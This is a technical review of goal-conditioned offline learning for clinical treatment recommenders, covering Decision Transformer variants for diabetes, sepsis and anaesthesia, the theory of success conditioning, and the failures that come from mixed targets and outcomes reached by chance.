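The first two were designed to run in rounds, in which the program acts, relabels what happened, retrains and acts again. The original Decision Transformer corresponds to a single round, which is all a hospital with an existing log can do without treating new patients.

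These methods attracted interest because they were simple and performed well in games and robot simulations. The Decision Transformer abstract stated informally that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions". Later theory does not support this in general. Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of training lead to the best policy if every action has only one possible result, and to nearly the best if there is only a little randomness, under further conditions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a single round of return conditioning, but also require the requested score to occur often enough in the log. Patients' responses to drugs are far from certain, so neither result guarantees the best treatment. The remaining question is whether the method at least improves on what doctors did.

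### What success conditioning optimises

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that it does, under conditions set out below, and calculates by how much. He shows that success conditioning is the exact solution of a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods look for the largest improvement within a limited distance of the old policy, because estimates based on old data become unreliable further away. For a single decision, the problem is to choose the policy π with the highest success rate, subject to

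χ²(π,μ) ≤ I(s)

The left side is the chi-squared distance between the new policy and past practice:

χ²(π,μ) = Σₐ [π(a|s) − μ(a|s)]² / μ(a|s)

Because of the division by μ(a|s), it is expensive to give a large share to a drug that doctors rarely chose. The right side, I(s), limits the distance. Russo calls it action-influence, and it measures how much the success rate varies with the doctors' choice of drug:

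I(s) = (variance of P(g|s,a) across the doctors' choices) / P(g|s)²

No developer sets this limit. It follows from the log, and it is high when doctors treated similar patients differently and the differences mattered.

Russo also proves that the relative improvement, the distance the policy moves, and the action-influence are equal in every state. All three can be checked in the invented clinic.

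- Relative improvement: success rises from 23% to 34.3%, and 0.343/0.23 − 1 = 0.49.
- Policy change: the three drugs contribute 0.19, 0.16 and 0.14 to the chi-squared distance, which add up to 0.49.
- Action-influence: the variance of the success rates is 0.0261, and 0.0261/0.23² = 0.49.

This follows from the Bayes formula. Let D(a) be a drug's success rate minus the average, divided by the average. The formula then becomes π(a|s,g) = μ(a|s) × [1 + D(a)]. The policy change and the action-influence both equal the average of D(a)² over the doctors' choices. The relative improvement, Σₐ π(a|s,g) D(a), equals the same average because D(a) averages zero over those choices. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other policy within the same chi-squared distance of past practice does better. Always choosing C would reach a 50% success rate, but its distance from past practice is 9, about 18 times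 the limit.

An average of squares can't be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. When a course of treatment involves several decisions, the identity gives the gain from changing the present decision while doctors make the later ones as before. Russo shows that the total gain is at least as large if the new policy also makes the later decisions.

The improvement can still be tiny. In Russo's example, past practice chose equally often between two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Success conditioning changes their shares from 50% each to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing the better option would give 0.505, so the method closes 1% of the gap. In the invented clinic it closes 42%, because the drugs differ much more. If every doctor had kept the current drug, action-influence would be zero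 and there would be nothing to reweight. Goal conditioning can therefore correct delayed intensification only where some doctors did intensify treatment for similar patients.

A developer can use the identity as a check before treating anyone. Measuring the improvement directly requires results from new patients, but a developer can measure the policy change by comparing the goal-conditioned model's prescriptions with a clone's. If they are nearly the same, the target is having little effect. A large difference is less informative, because the gain it implies is real only if the success rates in the log reflect what the drugs do.

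### Distant targets

The time between prescription and target also affects how much the target can change the model's recommendation. Suppose one doctor adds a second drug in March and another waits until June. By the following March, their patients may have the same HbA1c, so we can infer little from that result about what each doctor did a year earlier.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) proves that a later state never carries more information about the present action than an earlier one, provided the state contains everything relevant from the past. The later state carries less whenever different courses can merge, as they do in this example. As the information shrinks, the goal-conditioned policy moves back towards μ(a|s).

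In their simulated robot tasks, training on distant targets also harmed performance on near ones. A planning program gave every robot the same kind of nearby intermediate goals, so the difficulty of the test stayed constant. Goal-conditioned clones trained on more distant goals still succeeded much less often, and their actions depended less on the goal and more on the current state. It is unknown whether a clinical model's performance would fall as much, but the proof doesn't depend on robots. An HbA1c target two years away is likely to influence today's prescription less than a target for the next test.

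### When doctors had different targets

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that relabelling can produce a policy that does worse than the one behind the data, which at first seems to contradict Russo. They consider data from a program that used a different policy for each of several goals. Relabelling ignores the original goals, so it first averages these policies and then reweights the average by success. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging may lower performance by more than the reweighting raises it. In their example, the final policies perform about 13% worse than the original ones.

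The same effect can occur in the invented clinic. Suppose half of its doctors aim for an HbA1c below 7% and prescribe A, B and C in the proportions 20%, 60% and 20%. The other half have relaxed the target and always choose A, keeping the current drug. Together they still produce the logged proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Who prescribes | A | B | C | Patients below 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors together | 60% | 30% | 10% | 23% |
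| Model trained on the whole log | 26% | 52% | 22% | 34% |
| Doctors aiming for below 7% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 36% |
| Model trained only on those doctors' patients | 6% | 67% | 28% | 41% |

The model trained on the whole log beats the doctors' overall average of 23%, as Russo's theorem requires. It does worse than the doctors who were trying to reach the target, which is the loss Eysenbach and colleagues describe. The two results are compatible because they compare the model with different policies. Russo treats the log as the product of one policy and proves an improvement on that policy. Eysenbach and colleagues prove the same improvement over the average, but also compare the model with the separate policies that produced the log.

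If the log records each doctor's target, the developer can avoid the loss by including the target in the state, which separates the two groups of doctors. Eysenbach and colleagues propose another correction, which also requires knowing which doctors had which target. They divide the goal-conditioned shares by the clone's shares to get relative success rates, then use these rates to reweight the policy that originally pursued the goal. In the clinic, this gives the bottom row of the table.

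The loss is sometimes small. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%. It improved them by 149% when the researchers made some actions much more common than others in the data, and by 62% when they made some goals more common. Medical logs are unbalanced in both ways, so the small loss on the standard tasks is weak evidence that the loss would be small for medical logs.

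### Moving further from past practice

A developer who finds the improvement from 23% to 34% too cautious can give the success rates more weight. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, raise them to a power w:

π(a|s,g) ∝ μ(a|s) × P(g|s,a)ʷ

Setting w = 0 gives the clone, and w = 1 gives ordinary goal conditioning. With w = 3, the clinic's shares become 2%, 59% and 39%, and 43% of patients get below 7%. The user can change w after training because the method combines the outputs of a clone and a goal-conditioned model. In simulated robot tasks, w = 3 usually did better than w = 1. Success rose from 4% to 30% in one very large maze but fell from 46% to 41% in a different maze. Frans and colleagues did not test the method outside simulations.

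Another option is to repeat success conditioning, using each new policy as the past practice for the next round. In the clinic, success would rise from 34% after one round to 41% after two, 43% after three and 49% after fifteen. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds eventually reach the best policy that uses only actions already in use. If no doctor had ever started insulin, more rounds would not introduce it.

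For a single decision with fixed success rates, a developer could calculate all fifteen rounds from the original log. In a longer course of treatment, each round also changes the later prescriptions, which changes the chance of reaching the target after today's drug. The developer therefore needs results from patients treated under the latest policy for each round. If each HbA1c result takes three months, fifteen rounds would take almost four years.

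Brun and Sun acknowledge that this is slower than simply choosing the action with the highest success rate, but they suggest that slowness can be an advantage because it avoids drastic changes. In the clinic, the 50% success rate for insulin (C) comes from 100 patients and the 40% rate for the second drug (B) from 300, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points. Always choosing C would mean moving 90% of patients to a different treatment on that evidence. Goal conditioning shifts prescriptions less, but only because it takes into account how often doctors used each drug, not because it calculates uncertainty. The shares it gives B and C would stay the same if the log were a thousand times larger with the same proportions.

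### What the guarantee assumes

The Bayes formula holds for any log because it only describes frequencies, but the claim that 34% of new patients would reach the target needs stronger assumptions.

The most important condition is that the state includes at least the information that both influenced the prescriber's choice of drug and affects the result. Otherwise confounding can distort the success rates, and B's 40% may not hold for the patients who newly receive it. Russo's proof assumes that past prescriptions depended only on the state. He notes that the state may have to include the patient's full history, especially if the log mixes several policies.

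The proof also assumes exact conditioning, which a real model only approximates. For a single decision, Russo shows that if the model's loss on successful cases is Δ above the lowest possible value, its success rate differs from the ideal by at most √(Δ/2). A loss 0.01 too high therefore allows an error of up to 7 percentage points, compared with a gain of 11 points in the clinic. With several decisions the bound can be looser, because successful past courses of treatment include lucky responses that copying the prescriptions will not reproduce.

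The promised improvement applies only to the target, so a badly chosen target can make other results worse. For example, Russo shows that asking for a very high score can favour actions with erratic results over actions that are better on average.

Finally, the guarantee applies to a program that draws prescriptions at random in the new proportions. Showing only the most likely prescription raised success from 34% to 40% in the clinic, but it can also lower success. Suppose doctors give 90% of patients a drug that works 20% of the time and 10% a drug that works 60% of the time, so 24% of treatments succeed. Goal conditioning changes the shares to 75% and 25%, and drawing from these would raise success to 30%. A program that always showed the most likely drug would give everyone the weaker one, and success would fall to 20%, below the doctors' 24%.

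## Clinical recommenders that take a target as input

In theory, how much goal conditioning improves on past practice depends on how differently doctors treated similar patients. Several research groups have tried it on hospital records. Lee and colleagues believe their Clinical Decision Transformer, the diabetes recommender built on the Korean log, was the first clinical system of this kind. Its user enters a desired HbA1c along with the patient's history. Other groups have since built similar systems for sepsis and anaesthesia. None of these studies used its model to treat patients, so all their results are estimates from records or simulations.

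### How the diabetes model gets its targets

Hindsight relabelling can use any later result as a label. Lee and colleagues use only the lowest one. For each patient, they find the lowest HbA1c after the first admission, cut the history at that point, and attach the value to every prescription before the cut. They then repeat the procedure on the rest of the history. Here is how it would work for an invented patient with seven admissions:

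| Admission | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 9.1% | 8.4% | not measured | 7.9% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Target attached to the prescription | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 7.2% | none |

The lowest later value is the 6.9% at admission 5, so it becomes the target for the four prescriptions before it. The lowest value after that is 7.2%, which becomes the target for the prescriptions at admissions 5 and 6. The final prescription has no later result, so it is excluded. The missing test at admission 3 has little effect because the prescription written there still gets a target. Lee and colleagues chose this method partly because it can handle missing tests. Return conditioning needs a result at every step to calculate a total, and HbA1c is missing from 37% of admissions.

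The 4,788 patients yielded 9,406 sequences according to the main text, or 9,046 according to an appendix table. At least half of the sequences cover three admissions or fewer.

Cutting at the lowest value favours patients who had one unusually good result, whether through treatment or luck. It also produces targets with no date, so a user can request 7% but not say by when. In the example, "6.9%" refers to a result four admissions away at first and one admission away by the end, and the model has no input that distinguishes the two. The cut also removes history. Because admission 5 starts a new sequence, the model treats this patient as new even though the hospital has already prescribed four times.

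The target is one of 140 categories, from 4.0% to just under 18% in steps of 0.1. Because these are categories and not numbers, the design does not encode that 6.9% is close to 7.0%. The network has to learn this from an average of about 65 sequences per category, and presumably far fewer at the extremes.

### Missing tests and the training objective

Lee and colleagues give each laboratory test its own learned code for "not measured", whereas many recommenders fill in missing results with estimates before training. The network can therefore learn whatever a missing test implies about the patient. They also label each value by test and have the network process all the results from one admission together, so that it can, for example, use that day's blood glucose to interpret a missing HbA1c.

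Removing the labels and the joint reading only slightly reduced how well the model matched doctors' prescriptions. Recall minus the false-positive rate fell from 28.5 to 25.3 percentage points when the model saw a single admission, and from 86.9 to 85.8 when it saw more. The researchers did not report a separate test of the "not measured" codes.

Training maximises

Σₜ log P(aₜ | g, h₍ₜ₋₁₎, sₜ)

Here h₍ₜ₋₁₎ is the history of states and prescriptions up to the previous admission. The expression is the goal-conditioned cloning loss with the history written separately and the minus sign removed. The network, a small version of GPT-2, treats each of the 441 drug sets in the log as a single possible output.

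Lee and colleagues used 80% of the sequences for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They describe splitting sequences rather than patients, so unless they also kept each patient's sequences together, the model may have trained on one part of a patient's record and been tested on another.

### What happened when the requested HbA1c changed

To find out whether the target had any effect, the researchers made three kinds of request for each test sequence:

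- The normal request covers HbA1c values from 4.0% to 5.6%, which the American Diabetes Association considers normal.
- The lower request covers everything from 4.0% to just below the value that the patient actually went on to reach.
- The higher request covers everything from just above that value to just under 18%.

For each request, the program entered every target in the range and kept the drug set that the model gave the highest probability. A second model then estimated the patient's HbA1c at the next visit under the recommended drugs and under the drugs the doctor had prescribed. The table gives the average difference between the two estimates.

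| Recommendation | Estimated change in next HbA1c, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | −0.018 |
| Normal request | −0.091 |
| Lower request | −0.097 |
| Higher request | +0.073 |

All three requests moved the estimate in the intended direction. The higher request is a useful check, because a model that recommended more drugs to everyone would lower HbA1c whatever the user asked for. The 0.17 percentage point gap between the estimates for the lower and higher requests is the fairest measure of the target's effect, since both requests used the same trained network.

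The comparison with cloning is harder to interpret because the two models differ in architecture as well as in whether they take a target as input. Lee and colleagues built their clone from an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a history one step at a time, whereas the Clinical Decision Transformer has direct access to any earlier admission. A clone built on the same transformer would have separated the two effects.

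The changes are also small. A fall of 0.09 points corresponds to less than 3 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, by the American Diabetes Association's conversion. A patient with an HbA1c of 8.5% would fall to about 8.4%, still far from any target in the guidelines.

The true effect of the recommendations might be larger than this. The estimates cover only the next visit, but the targets in training were often several admissions away, and HbA1c takes about three months to reflect a new drug fully. The average also includes patients for whom the model chose the same drugs as the doctor, and their difference is exactly zero. The search may also have weakened the requests, because the program used whichever target in each range produced the most confident recommendation. For a patient who had reached 7.4%, the lower request included 7.3%, so the program could have used a target only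 0.1 percentage points lower.

However, the estimates depend on an evaluation model trained on records from the same hospital. The model learns to condense a patient's history into a summary that predicts the next HbA1c well but the doctor's prescription poorly. This is meant to keep the good health of patients who usually receive a drug from inflating the drug's estimated benefit. But the method can balance only characteristics that appear in the log, which omits frailty, for example.

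Lee and colleagues chose this evaluation model from three candidates because it had the lowest mean squared error, 0.377, when predicting HbA1c after real prescriptions. If the error is in squared percentage points, the typical error for one patient is about 0.6 points, several times the effect under study. Random errors largely cancel out when averaged over many patients, but a consistent error about one class of drug would not. The model's accuracy on the drugs that patients received is also weak evidence of its accuracy on drugs they did not receive.

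The experiment also does not show that a stricter target produces a larger fall. For any patient who had reached more than 5.6%, the lower request includes the whole normal range, so the nearly identical results are unsurprising. A clinic could not use the lower and higher requests in this form, because they are defined by the patient's future result.

Only the normal request of the three would be available for a new patient, and its target is below the 6.5% to 7% that guidelines recommend for most people. Pursuing that target with insulin could cause hypoglycaemia, which the log does not record. *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies* describes a general method that might help, in which the user specifies a goal and regions to avoid while reaching it. Applying the method to diabetes would require records of hypoglycaemia.

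### Agreement with the doctors' prescriptions

Lee and colleagues also compared the recommended drugs with the doctors' choices, using recall and the false-positive rate (the share of unprescribed drugs that the model recommended). They call the case where the model sees only one admission a cold start.

| Admissions the model sees | Recall: target model | Recall: clone | False positives: target model | False positives: clone |
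|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (cold start) | 32.9% | 44.1% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Two or more | 88.5% | 83.2% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Eleven or more | 94.4% | 77.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Suppose a doctor prescribed four of the 12 drug classes. In a cold start, the target model would recommend 1.3 of those four on average, and the clone would recommend 1.8. Lee and colleagues take the clone's higher false-positive rate as a sign that it recommends drugs too freely. But they tuned their own model on recall minus the false-positive rate, and on that measure the clone scores higher in a cold start, with about 38 points to the target model's 28.

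Recall more than doubles once the model's input includes an earlier admission, probably because patients usually stay on the same drugs, so the last prescription predicts the next one well. In the examples the researchers examined, part of the network concentrated on the previous admission's drugs. A rule that repeats the last prescription might also score well, but the study does not include one. The clone's recall falls in the longest histories, where an LSTM is more likely to lose earlier information, so the target model's lead there may come from its architecture.

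The comparison may also be unfair because the target model needs a target as input, and Lee and colleagues do not state which one they entered for this test. The obvious choice is the target already attached to each test sequence, which is the lowest HbA1c the patient later reached. If they used it, the model had information about the patient's future that the clone lacked. A patient whose HbA1c later fell to 6.5% is more likely to have received a stronger treatment, so this information could help the model predict the prescription. The code would show which target they used, but their project page lists it only as coming soon.

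If there was such a clue, it did not give the target model higher recall in a cold start, and its value for longer histories is unknown. High agreement with logged prescriptions is also a strange aim for a model that users are supposed to steer, because asking for a different result should sometimes lead to different drugs.

### Survival and organ function as targets in sepsis

In sepsis, doctors adjust intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, over hours instead of months. Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, built a recommender from the records of 19,633 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They presented an earlier version in *Empowering Clinicians with MeDT* at NeurIPS in 2023. Every four hours, the model chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25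 possible treatments.

Its user can set two kinds of target. One is the final outcome, which the researchers always set to survival when testing the model. The other is the patient's condition four hours later, measured by SAPS2, a severity score that rises as patients get sicker. The researchers divide SAPS2 into seven parts, for the heart and circulation, lungs, nervous system, kidneys, liver, blood and everything else. In training, the short-term target is the patient's actual set of scores at the next step.

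The recommender needs a short-term target because survival alone can hardly change its recommendations. Goal conditioning multiplies how often doctors gave a treatment by the treatment's success rate divided by the average success rate for similar patients. In this log, 91% of patients survived. For a patient with that average chance, a treatment that every patient survived would be multiplied by only 1/0.91, or about 1.1, so if doctors gave it 30% of the time, its share would rise to 33%. For a much sicker patient with a 60% chance of survival, its share could rise from 30% to 50%. Abdul Rahman and colleagues also suggest that the high survival rate explains why their model's doses stayed close to the doctors'.

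To estimate results, they trained another transformer to predict how a patient's condition changes after each treatment. They then alternated between the two models for ten steps, or 40 simulated hours, lowering the short-term severity target by a fixed amount at each step, and calculated the final SAPS2 score.

| Model | Targets | Final severity, all patients | Final severity, sickest patients |
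|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 40.50 | 40.29 |
| Decision Transformer | Survival | 40.38 | 40.06 |
| Medical Decision Transformer | Survival and organ scores | 40.31 | 40.35 |

This comparison is cleaner than the one in diabetes because all three models are transformers and each adds one kind of target to the model above it. Together, the two targets lowered the final score by 0.19 points, or less than 0.5 per cent. The standard errors are about 0.03 for all patients, so the gain over cloning is larger than variation between training runs would explain. The organ scores' 0.07-point contribution to that reduction could be due to chance. The standard errors do not account for mistakes in the model that predicts the patient's condition.

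For the sickest patients, the survival target alone gave the best score, but the standard errors were about 0.13, so the differences are uncertain. Abdul Rahman and colleagues suspect that the data included too few of these patients for the model to learn from the extra targets. Consistent with this, a separate experiment found that the model with only the survival target did better when trained on half of the data, while the model with organ scores did better when trained on 75% or more. More detailed targets give users more control, but leave fewer comparable patients in the log for each target.

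The average scores do not show how closely patients' conditions followed the requested values. The researchers plotted the predicted courses of some patients. For a few, the organ targets led to a steadier predicted recovery than the survival target alone. For others, the organ targets had no visible effect or made the predicted course worse.

A four-hour target, unlike a distant one, can also favor treatment that causes harm later. More fluid may improve blood pressure, and with it the circulation score, by the next measurement, but Abdul Rahman and colleagues note that too much fluid can build up in the tissues and later damage organs. They acknowledge that specialists still disagree about the right short-term targets in sepsis, so a clinician using this system would have to choose targets without a medical consensus.

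Confounding in the log may also distort these predicted courses. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare (2026)* points out that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record captures only partly.

*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains in sepsis. Its target is the total fall in severity over the rest of the stay, with later falls counting slightly less. It also uses a language model to encode short descriptions of the patient's condition, recent response to treatment and current risks. Over ten steps on MIMIC-III, predicted severity fell by 8.75 points with ClinSDT and 1.72 with an ordinary Decision Transformer, and rose by 0.22 with a clone.

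These numbers cannot be compared directly, because a different forecasting model scored each method, and Wu and colleagues say the scores do not share a common scale. In the second stage of training, they also adjust the recommender towards treatments that its own forecaster scores highly. If the forecaster overestimates a treatment's benefit, the recommender learns to choose that treatment, and the same forecaster then gives the choice too high a score. On the larger MIMIC-IV database, the predicted fall was only 0.45 points.

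The test also gave the target-based methods information from the future. For each patient, the researchers entered as the target the total improvement the real patient went on to achieve, and kept it fixed throughout the simulated treatment. The clone did not receive this number. A doctor could not know it in advance, and the study does not show what would happen if the doctor requested a different one.

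### Stricter blood-pressure targets during surgery

*Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an anaesthesia system for bone and joint operations. It comes closer to the test a user would want, which is to tighten the target gradually and see whether the estimated result follows. Low blood pressure during an operation is associated with damage to the heart and kidneys. The system suggests changes to fluids, vasopressors and the depth of anaesthesia.

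They measure low blood pressure by both its depth and its duration:

HB(T) = ∫ max(0, T − MAP(t)) dt

MAP(t) is the mean arterial pressure at time t, and T is a threshold such as 65 millimetres of mercury. With T at 65, 10 minutes at 55 count as 10 × 10 = 100, the same as 20 minutes at 60. Time above the threshold counts as zero.

The recommender is a return-conditioned Decision Transformer with two safeguards. During training, a penalty discourages it from departing far from what clinicians did in similar situations. When it makes a recommendation, a filter removes any action that exceeds guideline limits on dose or rate, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions to sum to 1. The system can also withhold a recommendation when its uncertainty is too high.

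Mao and colleagues estimated the results from past operations by off-policy evaluation.

| Policy | Estimated return | Median difference from the doctors' doses | Estimated reduction in low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-conditioned system | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Doctors | 0.72 | 0 | Reference |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Random actions within the limits | 0.40 | 0.38 | Negative |

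The reductions are presumably fractions, so 0.18 would mean 18% less low blood pressure than under the doctors' treatment. As the target became stricter, the estimated reduction grew smoothly and then levelled off. This graded response is better evidence of control than a result for a single target.

Mao and colleagues attribute the plateau to a physiological limit, which is plausible because no drug can remove every episode of low blood pressure. But the penalty for departing from clinicians' behaviour, the dose limits, or a shortage of operations in which patients had almost no low blood pressure could also produce a plateau. Such a shortage would leave the model with few examples of how to meet the strictest targets. Retraining with a weaker penalty would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the plateau moved, physiology could not be its only cause.

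The comparison with cloning probably overstates what the target contributed. A perfect clone would match the doctors' return of 0.72, but this one scored 0.65, and its doses were further from the doctors' than the target-conditioned system's were. Part of the difference between the two models may therefore come from poor imitation. The target-conditioned system's improvement over the doctors, from 0.72 to 0.78, is a better guide to the target's contribution. The 95% intervals do not overlap, although they cover only sampling error.

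The clone's results are also hard to reconcile, because it has a lower estimated return than the doctors but less hypotension. Either the return depends on something besides hypotension, or at least one of the estimates is wrong. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded reasons for treatment and a lack of comparable past cases could bias their results. They propose running the system silently alongside normal care before any anaesthetist sees its suggestions.

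### A simulated clinic where the true results are known

In a simulation, researchers can apply each policy and observe the outcome, so they don't need a second model to estimate what would have happened. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses EpiCare, a simulated clinic with eight versions that differ in how the disease behaves. Its training records are modeled on doctors who avoid risky treatments when a patient's symptoms pass certain thresholds.

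Each model received two targets, a moderate score set at 40% of the highest in the records and an ambitious one set at 80%. An ordinary Decision Transformer hardly responded to them. At both targets, its results differed only marginally from a behavior clone's, as did those of a related model trained to fill in missing parts of a treatment course.

Pei and colleagues argue that models perform poorly on targets with few examples in the data. The simulated doctors' consistency may also have weakened the response to the target, since goal conditioning has little to reweight when similar patients all receive the same treatment. Real doctors vary more, but the small effects in diabetes and sepsis suggest that the weak response is not limited to this simulation.

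Their own system, Doctor, did respond to the requested target. It generates several possible treatments, estimates the long-term score of each, and chooses the one whose estimate is closest to the target. Compared with cloning, it raised the average score by 22% and lowered the rate of adverse events by 52% at the moderate target. At the ambitious target, it raised the score by 65% and lowered the rate by 40%. A user could therefore accept more adverse events in return for a greater benefit. These results come from a simulated clinic whose diseases are much simpler than real ones.

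Such a trade-off is difficult to express as a single target like an HbA1c of 7%. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative for people with type 1 diabetes. The user marks stretches of past data by how desirable the results were, and a model learns a score from these marks. A second model learns insulin doses that improve the score while staying close to a safe strategy, and a sliding scale adjusts how strongly the preference affects the dose. Someone has to label the data first, but the user does not have to translate a preference into a number. Emerson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated patients.

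## Targets that were reached by chance

Some prescriptions reliably produce the result that followed them, while others produce it only occasionally, when the patient happens to respond well. Hindsight relabelling treats both as good examples. This does little harm if all the drugs are about equally predictable, but it can reverse the recommendation if one drug's results vary much more than another's.

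### A steady drug and a variable drug

Suppose the doctors in a clinic give two drugs equally often to patients with the same recorded state. HbA1c at the next test averages 6.9% on the steady drug, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 7.5% on the variable drug, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Both sets of results are normally distributed, and nothing in the record shows who will respond well. The steady drug is better on average and safer, since 31% of patients on the variable drug end up above 8% and practically nobody on the steady drug does.

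Because doctors used the drugs equally often, the model's shares depend only on how often each drug met the requested target.

| Request | Steady drug meets it | Variable drug meets it | Model's share for the steady drug | Average HbA1c with the model's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.0% | 84% | 31% | 73% | 7.06% |
| Below 6.8% | 16% | 24% | 40% | 7.26% |
| Below 6.5% | 0.003% | 16% | 0.02% | 7.50% |
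| Below 6.0% | Almost never | 7% | Almost 0% | 7.50% |

Past practice gives an average of 7.20%. A target of less than 7.0% improves on that average, but a target of less than 6.0% makes it worse, because the model then recommends the variable drug for almost everyone. This accurately reflects the log, where nearly all the patients who fell below 6.0% were taking that drug. But 93% of the new patients given it on this basis will miss the target, and a larger log would not change the recommendation.

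### Which targets a copied policy can reach every time

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes the same problem for return conditioning. Its simplest example is a game with three choices, each equally common in the log. One choice always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of them gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5.

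Suppose a user asks for a return of 1. Of the logged rounds that returned 1, two-thirds came from the safe choice and one-third from this gamble. A model that copies those proportions gets an average return of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the safe choice always returns 1.

Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if the policy trained to reach it does so every time. They prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, this happens exactly when

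P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, goal reached)

The left side is the probability of the next state given everything that came before, and the right side is the same probability among only the courses that reached the goal. A successful course of treatment consists of the doctor's prescriptions and the patient's responses, and the model can copy only the prescriptions. New patients will respond in the same way if the responses in successful courses were typical, but they will often do worse if those responses were unusually good.

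An earlier version of the proof used only the latest state and action. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires a policy that uses the whole history.

HbA1c targets will rarely meet this condition. Even for the steady drug, 84% of all next results are below 7.0%, compared with 100% among the patients who reached the target. Asking for less than 7.0% therefore can't guarantee success for every patient, but it still improved the clinic's average.

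### Replacing results with averages

The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, labels each course with the average result of similar courses instead of its own result. It begins by training a neural network to sort the courses into clusters, using a loss with two terms:

−β₁ log P(aₜ | sₜ, cluster) + β₂ log P(sₜ₊₁ | history up to aₜ, cluster)

The β terms are weights that the developer chooses. The first term favours clusters that help predict the next action, and the second penalises clusters that help predict how the environment responded. A cluster of lucky courses would therefore raise the loss, because knowing that a course belonged to it would help predict good responses. Without the first term, the network could avoid the penalty by putting every course in one cluster.

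ESPER then estimates the average return in each cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model with these averages as the targets. In the two-drug clinic, ideal clusters would separate the drugs, so every course on the steady drug would have the label 6.9% and every course on the variable drug 7.5%. A request for 6.9% would always produce the steady drug. No course would have the label 6.0%, so the developer could see that neither drug achieves that result on average.

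Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling game and two harder games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the logged games come from a player that always drops pieces there and relies on that mistake to win. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the player scores 1 for building a tile worth 128 and 0 otherwise. The highest possible average is 1 in all three games. They compared ESPER with methods including Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action.

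| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of ESPER's lead in Connect Four is unclear. The Decision Transformer scores 0.80 in the main results, but the text reports no more than 0.2 for return conditioning, and a simpler network scored 0.24. The 2048 results are more consistent, at 0.57 and 0.56 for the two networks. Training on all 5 million steps of the 2048 log instead of 5% did not improve return conditioning, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain its low score.

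ESPER would be harder to use on hospital records. Paster and colleagues warn that the clustering may fail if the program cannot learn to predict the next state reasonably well. Many causes of a patient's next HbA1c are missing from the log, which makes that prediction harder. They tested only total scores as targets, and found that the clustering can vary from one training run to the next.

### How ambitious a target can be

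Both failures are consistent with Russo's theorem that exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of the chosen event. In the clinic, asking for an HbA1c below 6.0% raises the chance of that result from 3.3% to 6.7%, even though average HbA1c gets worse. In the gambling game, asking for a return of 1 raises the chance of receiving exactly 1 from 50% to 83%. Paster and colleagues judge a policy by its average score, and a policy can make one event more likely while doing badly the rest of the time.

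Russo also calculates how well a threshold serves a different objective, such as the average score. The benchmark is a faithful yes-or-no label, which he obtains by scaling the score to run from 0 to 1 and marking each course as a success with a probability equal to its score. More successes then mean a higher average score. For a single decision, the gain from using a threshold instead is

gain with threshold / gain with faithful label = √(Ĩ/I) × correlation

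The action-influences I and Ĩ describe how much the success rate varies with the choice of action, under the faithful label and the threshold respectively. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the label and their advantages under the threshold. A threshold can therefore produce a larger gain by separating the actions more sharply, but it makes the average worse if the correlation is negative. With two drugs, the correlation can only be +1 or −1. In the clinic it changes sign at a threshold of 6.83%, where both drugs succeed equally often.

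The faithful label is safer but has less effect on which drug the model prescribes. Suppose the score falls in a straight line from 1 at an HbA1c of 5% to 0 at 10%, ignoring the dangers of very low blood sugar. The steady drug averages a score of 0.62 and the variable drug 0.50, so the model gives the steady drug 55% of prescriptions, compared with 73% when it is asked for an HbA1c below 7.0%.

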